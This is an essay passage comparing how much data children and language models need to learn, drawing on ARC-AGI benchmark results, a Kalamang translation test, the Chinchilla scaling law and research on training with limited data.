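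Performance also depends on how the grid is presented. Language models usually receive it as rows of digits, which puts vertically adjacent cells far apart in the text. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treated each grid as an image and trained a standard vision network from scratch on ARC data alone. With test-time training, the network reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to average human performance. Some of the language models' early failures may therefore have been failures to represent the grid's layout correctly.

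Other small systems support the same point about size. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, has about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used a search program with some core-knowledge pattern-matchers and no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But these systems were built for ARC or similar tasks, and can't translate a sentence or use an invented word. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, adds that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

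By late 2026, contestants were combining most of these methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write grid-transforming programs and test them on the examples, and another agent revises their answers. Its language model has 176 billion parameters, almost the same number as GPT-3, and Frieder compressed it to run on the contest's hardware. GPT-3 solved none of the easier puzzles, so the difference must come from something other than parameter count. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices.

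### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to try things, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. This is much closer to the exploration Gopnik describes in children than a page of fixed examples.

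The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the machine took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a machine can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, which may offset small losses elsewhere in the same game.

An average person would score below the 100% that ARC Prize gives for human performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept it if at least two finished every level. The baseline for a level is the action count of a middling performer among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it.

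At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores information between moves. The standard harness preserves only the notes the model saves, while a provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. The table adds the later results that Faisal reports.

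| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes most of Astra's score to the harness. The harness clearly matters, since in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed a similar effect for GPT-5.6 from keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. But the best score on the standard harness rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September, so the newer model must have been much better too.

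A harness can also contain human ideas about how to play. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This method scored about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. ARC Prize does not count scores on the public games as evidence of general ability, because those games are easier and a developer can tailor a system to them.

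GPT-6 Astra made its own compact symbolic models of the games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs such models, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he also doubted that success here proved general intelligence, and complained that little is known about how the system works. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size, reasoning or practice on similar games.

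### Learning a language from one grammar book

Another unfamiliar task is translating a language that hardly appears on the web. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models several hundred pages of reference material, including a grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and some translated sentences. They then tested the models on translating new sentences into and out of Kalamang.

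For comparison, Tanzer learned Kalamang from the same material. The scores below use chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a correct one.

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The human baseline is one person, who is also a researcher in the field, so it is a weak guide to what people in general could do. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, did about as well as this person in one direction, translating into Kalamang.

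In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. They therefore disputed the impression that the model had read the grammar and applied its rules as a student would. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on such examples did about as well as a language model with the book. The explanations seemed to help more with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

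Meta's results for Llama 4 (2025) fit this fairly well. Its Maverick model scored 54.0 when translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with the whole book. More explanation did not help, though the longer prompt may itself have made the task harder.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest a less damning explanation in *Read it in Two Steps*. They tested models on Zhuang, a language of southern China, and the models often failed to find the relevant rule in a grammar. When given the right rule, models could apply it if it was simple but struggled if it was complicated. Rewriting the rules as computer code helped models both find and apply them. The models could therefore learn something from an explanation, but in a long book they mostly relied on examples.

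### What a high score can settle

Supporters of the capacity thesis can fairly say that systems built on language models now work out unfamiliar rules, which many critics thought they could not do. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are the best evidence, because the private games differ from the public ones by design. The scores don't show that capacity was the cause, because the largest improvements came with new training, reasoning at test time and better use of memory, and none of the tests varied model size while keeping everything else the same.

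A supporter of the other-means thesis can accept the scores and point out that the best systems got them by forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it, as the preschoolers with the blicket machine seem to have done. But this also weakens the claim that a machine of this kind cannot learn in these ways. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which did not supply a strategy for the games.

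A solver may also produce a correct answer while having learned less than the answer suggests. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a solver can reuse a puzzle's rule in closely related problems, as well as produce the right grid. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so a machine can reason for any length of time between them. The standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

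Neither ARC nor the Kalamang test controls for experience, the other term in the denominator of Chollet's formula. The people who set the ARC baselines had spent years handling objects and perhaps playing video games, while the models had trained on enormous amounts of text and possibly on many similar puzzles. The Kalamang test has the same problem, since both Tanzer and the models had already learned English and a good deal about other languages. Visser's grammar is also free online, so newer models may have trained on it. Tanzer and colleagues compare the task to learning a second language rather than a first. A child learns a first language without a grammar book or another language to translate from.

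## How much more data models need than children

To compare the language that children and models learn from, researchers record how much people say around children and multiply. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used transcripts from 42 children, who heard an average of about 1,537 words an hour from adults. He assumed 12 waking hours a day, or about 365 a month:

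1,537 words an hour × 365 hours = about 561,000 words a month

At that rate, a child has heard about 20 million words by age three. Frank's range across homes is 100,000 to 1 million words a month. At the middle rate, a child would hear about 81 million words by age 12. This fits the estimate in *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) that an American child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the onset of adolescence.

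Estimates for adults also count the words they have read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour, which gives roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Frank (2023) estimated an upper limit of about 400 million words for a 20-year-old who had spent much of the past 10 to 15 years reading two or three books a week.

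GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion and its Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Companies usually keep the figures for their strongest models secret, but Patel estimates that they range from tens to hundreds of trillions. The last two columns of the table divide a model's training tokens by the middle estimate of a person's words.

| Age | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate | GPT-3 ÷ person | Llama 4 Scout ÷ person |
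|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 million | 20 million | 36 million | 15,000 | 2 million |
| 12 | 14 million | 81 million | 144 million | 3,700 | 500,000 |
| 20 | 24 million | 200 million | 400 million | 1,500 | 200,000 |

Models therefore see between about 750 times as much language as a person (GPT-3 compared with an adult who reads constantly) and about 11 million times as much (Llama 4 Scout compared with a three-year-old in a quiet home). These ratios compare models' tokens with people's words, and tokens are smaller. Counting both in tokens would only roughly halve the ratios, since 24 million words in Frank's transcripts of speech around children made about 47 million tokens.

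The gap grew more than a hundredfold between GPT-3 and Llama 4 Scout because developers chose to train on larger corpora. A corpus may be far larger than a model needs to reach a given level. Models also learn things no child does. Llama 3's training text covered dozens of languages, and 17% of it was computer code. Frank pointed out in 2023 that researchers tend to give models complicated reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help, which makes any comparison of results uncertain. But adults could pass most of the tests that researchers were then giving to models, and those adults had learned from a few hundred million words at most, so different tests can't account for a gap of this size.

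### What children see and touch

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he compared a four-year-old's vision with the text used to train a large model:

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes = about 10¹⁵ bytes

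text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

By this count the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun later put both figures at about 10¹⁴ bytes, at a 2026 conference in Paris, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His first estimate for the optic nerve was probably too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* suggests about 2 million bytes a second instead of 20 million, which would bring the child's total down to his later figure.

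A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the data gap comes from unfair comparisons. It redoes the comparison using measurements from guinea-pig retinas, which suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The essay adds only a fifth for the second eye, because it sees nearly the same scene. By this estimate, a child has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. Forty trillion tokens hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each carries four bits, so the child has received 15 times as much data.

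If a bit of vision taught as much as a bit of text, there would be no data gap to explain. Vision could plausibly reduce the number of words a child needs. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at a striped animal already knows how to pick out animals and stripes, and only has to attach the name. A model trained on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

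But most of what reaches the eye is repetition. Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw rate "meaningless" and gives the example of someone sitting in a room and staring at a computer screen. Children also watch the same video hundreds of times. As the author of the scaling hypothesis, Branwen has reason to want the gap explained, yet he finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. LeCun partly agrees about redundancy. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says a system learning from video has to discard the many details it can't predict. Whatever a child discards in this way should not count as useful data.

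Whether the child or the model has more data depends on the unit. Branwen notes that an image usually amounts to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child takes in one new image of 300 tokens every waking second, the roughly 200 million waking seconds before age 12 make 60 billion tokens. That is about 700 times fewer than Llama 4 Scout's text, although the same child is ahead by a factor of 15 in bits. Patel's estimate for all the senses up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave the child behind by a factor of about a thousand.

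Blind people provide a better test than either sum. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the LessWrong essay, estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data sent to the brain. Yet he thinks people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else except at tasks that depend on the missing sense. Patel agrees, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Branwen, who is more cautious, thinks deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but that their ability to reason about new problems is often normal. None of the three gives test results.

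IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun's answer that blind children get their data through touch. Touch may well teach a child that objects are solid and stay where one puts them. But if Byrnes's percentage is even roughly right, touch can't supply as much data as vision does, so a child can evidently manage with a hundredth of the usual sensory data. That undermines the byte count as an explanation, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop from text alone, because deafblind children still move about, handle things and feel what their actions do.

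Current models also learn from images, and Byrnes says that this visual data should be counted in the comparison too. If seeing the world greatly reduced the need for text, models trained on images should need much less of it. Branwen reported in 2024 that adding other kinds of data had not much changed how fast models improve with scale. In theory, children's sensory data could account for anything from none of the gap to all of it, but the evidence from blind people and from models suggests that it accounts for little or none.

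### What evolution supplies

A language model's parameters are random numbers before training, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. Many people conclude that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. On this view, a fair count of a child's data would include everything its ancestors experienced.

Patel objects that the results would not fit in the genome. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome is in fact nearer 750 megabytes, since it has about 3 billion pairs of letters and each pair can hold two bits. GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes if each takes two bytes. The brain has something like 150 trillion connections between its cells, or 25,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes can't specify the strength of each connection, and they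 certainly can't contain English vocabulary or the rules of chess.

But a short instruction can save a learner a lot of data. "Expect an object to move as one piece" takes a few words to state and applies to every object a child sees. Engineers do the same when they design an image-recognition network to look for the same patterns in every part of a picture. The rule takes a few lines of code, and with it the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

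A commenter on the LessWrong essay cited research from 2021 in which programmers built basic concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals into a game-playing system. The system then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. Byrnes replied that it did not use deep learning, so it could not show what a neural network would do. Another participant thought the result mattered for that very reason, because if an ordinary learning method with good starting assumptions can match people, much of people's efficiency may come from their assumptions rather than from a better way of learning.

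Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, while the brain's detailed knowledge still comes from experience. Curiosity may be one of those goals. Some of the hardest Atari games give almost no reward until the player has explored for a long time, and programs used to fail at them completely. Agent57, a program that generates its own reward for reaching new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set, although it needed a huge amount of play.

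Nobody yet knows how many words of data such a prior saves, because the saving does not depend on the prior's length. The genome is too small to hold knowledge of particular words and facts, but the core knowledge that Spelke describes would be small enough to inherit.

This makes evolution an awkward defence of the capacity thesis. If evolution explains the gap, a model has to learn from its training text what children inherit, and it may need the extra trillions of words to do so.

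### Infancy as pretraining

Foals walk on the day they are born, but human babies take about a year. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, reject the usual explanation that babies are born early, with immature brains, because a larger head would not fit through the birth canal. They cite a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, which places human birth relatively late in the sequence. Brain scans also show that several networks in a newborn's brain already resemble an adult's, and that within the first months infants' brains respond differently to faces, places and bodies.

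Cusack and colleagues hypothesize that infants are helpless for so long because they are doing something like pretraining. A foundation model is a large network that can quickly learn many tasks after pretraining. Similarly, a baby might spend months learning how sights and sounds go together before using that knowledge to walk and talk. But Cusack and colleagues also note that macaques seem to develop similar visual representations in a much shorter period of helplessness, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis.

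If they are right, a three-year-old's guess at the meaning of "chromium" is comparable to what GPT-3 does with a prompt, and the slow learning before it is comparable to pretraining. Vocabulary growth fits this comparison. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day. Frank analysed parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and estimated from the English data that the number of times a child needs to hear a word falls steeply with age. Some of that fall may only reflect older children's better pronunciation.

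The reply therefore removes most of the gap on a new task, at least when the task fits in a prompt. Models now pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, and the best ones learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people. The reply does much less for skills that require changing the model's weights. Patel says that developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each professional skill. An educated person can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers. Patel also says that in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student tries it once or twice.

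The same disagreement arises over driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice. According to the LessWrong essay, those hours come after nearly two decades of other experience. Patel counts the earlier years as training data too and still finds that self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Byrnes adds that nobody has a general learning program that could train for the equivalent of 18 years by watching videos, reading and playing in virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Such a program would have been a much easier route to a self-driving car. According to the LessWrong essay, one obstacle is that a large enough network would not fit on a car's computer.

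Treating infancy as pretraining also doesn't change the total amount of data a child gets. Cusack and colleagues, who propose this view, say that machines still need tens of thousands of times more data than infants do.

### A video game without familiar cues

Researchers can partly remove the advantage of a person's preparation by making it useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as they could with the arrow keys, without explaining the goal.

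| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, so that real objects do not stand out | 7.7 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
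| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Screen turned on its side | about 3 minutes |
| Left and right, and up and down, reversed on the keyboard | about 3 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | about 20 minutes |

In the last version players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and wandered almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The most general assumptions were the most useful. Players did worse when they could no longer assume that distinct objects are worth visiting, or that similar things behave alike, than when they could not recognise a key or a door.

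The original game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program, which started with no experience and received a reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million either way. Unfamiliar graphics cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in the smaller game too, the advantage would fall to roughly 120-fold. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that familiar visual cues account for perhaps a factor of ten in the human advantage, and that a factor of a hundred would remain without them.

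Even then, the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program also had a prior, because its network was of a type that detects the same patterns everywhere in an image. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike.

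All the players were adults, so Dubey and colleagues could not tell which of the players' assumptions were innate and which were learned. The results therefore support the evolution reply and the infancy reply equally. They also show that strong assumptions can be a disadvantage, as they were for the students with the blicket machine. In another small game, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, while a program moving at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

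Later programs have needed much less play. The LessWrong essay describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did worst in games where rewards were rare and a player had to explore. In Private Eye, it scored about 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. Prior knowledge would probably help most in such games.

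### Using the same text more than once

Some of the remaining gap exists because web text has been cheap, so developers have had little reason to get more out of each page. The LessWrong essay notes that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text. That alone would cut the ratio between Llama 4 Scout's data and an adult's from 200,000 to about 50,000.

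Developers can also generate new text from old. In one method, a model learns how related documents in its training text resemble each other, then writes new documents on the same themes. In models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much original text would have given. Both methods use extra computation to reduce the amount of data needed.

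Byrnes doubts that reusing text makes models more like people. A person replaying a memory usually isn't paying attention to anything new, so in his view replay replaces fresh experience rather than adding to it. Either way, reusing text narrows the gap by a factor of perhaps 4 to 20, while the full gap is a factor of tens or hundreds of thousands. The LessWrong essay attributes part of the remaining gap to the size of the human brain, which has far more connections than any current model has parameters.

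## Whether greater capacity can close the gap

When two language models train on the same text, the larger one usually reaches a given loss after fewer tokens. The human brain has perhaps 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a child's network is far larger than any language model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel puts the ratio at 20, comparing 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in the strongest current models. Children might then need little data simply because their networks are so large, and models might catch up once they are 10 or 100 times larger.

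This is the scaling view's best reply to the data gap, because it treats the child's efficiency as evidence that capacity matters. It also makes some biological sense. A developer can usually get more text, but a child hears a limited number of words, so evolution may have had to favour a big brain instead. Patel rejects the reply, arguing that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data a model needs by a factor of only about ten. The scaling law he relies on is simple enough to check.

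### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues published the law in 2022, after training more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same team trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
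- A and B set the size of the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data.
- α and β set how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a chart and fitted the law again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the published exponents had made the fit worse. Their corrected version is

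L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.9739. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term, 0.0815, but leave the data term, 0.0752, unchanged. A model with unlimited parameters could therefore reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens, at which point the data term would be 0.1567.

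The same reasoning gives a general formula. The computation used in training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between parameters and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. At that point, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss exactly as much as a 1% increase in D:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, only the data term is left. To keep the loss the same, the smaller amount of data, D′, has to satisfy

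B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

which rearranges to

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

A and B cancel, so the saving depends only on the exponents. The original values, 0.34 and 0.28, give a factor of about 8.5, and the corrected ones give 7.1. Changing either corrected exponent by its standard error keeps the factor between about 6.6 and 7.8, so Patel's factor of ten is slightly high.

A brain is finite, so its size would reduce the data needed by less than an infinitely large model's would. Under the corrected law, a model with 20 times as many parameters would need about a quarter of the data, and one with 1,000 times as many would need about a sixth.

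### How much of the gap would remain

Few real models are compute-optimal. GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. The table applies the corrected law to four cases and compares the result with the roughly 200 million words an adult has heard or read. The third model is hypothetical, and the last uses Patel's rough figures for the strongest models.

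| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens needed with unlimited parameters | Multiple of an adult's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 110 billion | 550 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 190 billion | 940 |
| Small model, long training | 8 billion | 16 trillion | 91 billion | 460 |
| Strongest current models | 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 12 trillion | 60,000 |

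These estimates are rough, since A and B come from DeepMind's models and text, but they show that the benefit of extra size depends heavily on the model's starting size. The small model could use about 175 times less data if it were larger, so much of its data gap comes from being kept small. GPT-3 was already oversized, and making it larger would reduce the data it needs by less than a factor of three. In every case, the model would still need hundreds or thousands of times as many words as a person.

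The Chinchilla law is least accurate when model size and training data are badly matched, as they would be for a child. An adult who has 150 trillion synapses and has encountered 200 million words has 750,000 synapses per word. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar computation, for unknown reasons.

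Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed a correction for such cases:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. In the two main collections of training runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On the largest runs in Meta's own collection, which were not used in the fit, the average error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%.

The new exponent doesn't change the formula for the saving, because it applies to the whole bracket and anything that leaves the bracket unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged. The exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted give savings of about 2.6 to 8.6, compared with about 4 to 14 when they fitted the older law to the same runs. They also found that extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more data. This counts against the argument from brain size, because it suggests that extra capacity helps least when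 data is scarce.

A more basic problem with using loss to compare models and children is that a child doesn't have to predict text as well as a language model does. The calculation only estimates how much data a larger model needs to predict text as well as a smaller one. Gwern Branwen now thinks that even GPT-2 was better than people at predicting the next token, although people understood far more. Xie and colleagues found that larger models could learn better from prompts than smaller models with the same pretraining loss. Greater capacity might therefore help few-shot learning more than these formulas suggest, but the formulas can't be used to estimate how much.

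### Training with little text and plenty of computation

The Chinchilla law describes models that see each token about once and train in the usual way. A developer with little text can repeat it, but too much repetition causes overfitting. The model learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) studied repetition in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its formula assumes that more repetition never raises the loss, and the fit excludes most of the runs that overfitted.

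Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, which is close to the number of words an adult has encountered. With standard training, repeating the text eventually raised the loss, and so did enlarging the model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

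The remedy was much stronger regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training text too closely. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The largest models needed a setting of 3.2, while the usual one is 0.1. With the right setting, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed this curve, with N in billions:

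loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Regularisation made extra parameters useful again, but the curve puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model less than 0.04 above 3.43, the limit for an infinitely large model, so there is little left to gain from adding more. The curve is based on only four model sizes, but it is the most direct test of the size argument at a human scale of data.

Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn only one set of useful patterns, and each model in the ensemble learns a different set.

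Kim and colleagues estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of using larger models, more of them and better settings. This estimate is for unlimited computation, so nobody has trained such a system. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Most of the advantage therefore required the ensemble's capacity only during training.

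Later methods have saved more data. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Another method has since cut the data needed by a factor of about 13 in the same setting.

A model can also do more computation without having more parameters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words and passed each token through the same block of the network repeatedly. With about 10 million words, the best of these models used 16 passes and averaged 46.2% on three language tests, compared with 45.1% for the best ordinary model.

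Trained on 100 million words, a repeating model with 124 million parameters did better on grammar than an ordinary model ten times its size. The ordinary model did better on a test of knowledge about the properties of things, such as animals. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that extra parameters help with such questions because they store associations between concepts and properties. If so, learning grammar and learning facts may require different amounts of capacity.

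These methods save much more data than enlarging a model does, but not enough to match a person. Dividing the last column of the earlier table by 13 leaves a gap of about 35 to 70 times for the three older or smaller models, and about 4,600 times for the strongest. Even these estimates are too optimistic, because they count some of the benefit of size twice and assume that results from small experiments would hold for hundreds of billions of tokens.

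### Gwern's proposal for oversized networks

Branwen accepts that current training can't explain human efficiency, but he doesn't conclude that size is irrelevant. He suggests that people's brains are far too large for their data by the usual standards, and that this is why they generalise well. To copy this, a developer would:

1. Build a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion.
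2. Train it on about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible and to contain little repetition.
3. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters.

The idea comes partly from grokking, which researchers have seen in small networks. A network learning a simple kind of arithmetic may memorise every answer in its training data and fail on all other sums. With enough further training, the network sometimes starts to get the other sums right, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Branwen thinks large changes to the parameters could push a huge network out of the memorising solution in the same way. He calls this "catapulting".

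The proposal would explain some odd facts about people. Most adults remember almost nothing of early childhood and can't recite a page they have just read, while language models memorise whole pages. On Branwen's account, forgetting is a by-product of a search for general methods. Children's sudden advances and strange mistakes would correspond to periods when the learning rate is high.

Branwen rates the proposal "unlikely", and he knows of essentially no research on language models of this size trained in this way. The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports his emphasis on heavy regularisation, but nothing in their curve suggests that a much larger single model would do much better. Branwen could answer that a smooth curve cannot be used to predict a sudden change late in training, but this makes the full proposal hard to test without an enormous network. He suggests a smaller trial,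 in which researchers train small models on arithmetic and check whether the new schedule makes them improve faster on the hardest sums.

### Less is more

Some developmental psychologists have argued that children learn language well because they can take in so little at once. Elissa Newport set out this "less is more" hypothesis in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990). Part of her evidence came from deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades but had started at different ages. Those who had signed from birth were best at building complex signs out of meaningful parts, and those who had started after age 12 were worst. The late starters often used a fixed whole sign where a native signer would have combined several parts.

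Newport thought that adults' better memory might cause this difficulty. Suppose a sign has three parts and its meaning has three elements. There are seven ways to choose one or more parts and seven ways to choose one or more elements, so a learner who remembers everything faces 49 possible pairings. A child who remembers only one part and one element has one pairing to consider. That pairing will often be wrong, but over many encounters the reliable pairings will recur.

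In *Learning and development in neural networks: the importance of starting small* (1993), Jeffrey Elman tested a similar idea by training a small recurrent neural network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some of which had a clause between a noun and its verb. The network failed when it got the full mixture of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture when he first wiped its memory every three or four words and then slowly lengthened the interval. Limiting the network's memory early in training seemed to help in the same way as starting with simple sentences.

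Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the advantage. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence: how important is starting small?* (1999), they trained similar networks on similar languages, and the networks that started with the full language generally did as well or better. Starting with simple sentences did the most harm when the language also had realistic restrictions on which nouns went with which verbs. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because of training settings such as the size of its starting weights. They also pointed out that a recurrent network already learns short-range patterns before long-range ones, so restricting its memory is unnecessary.

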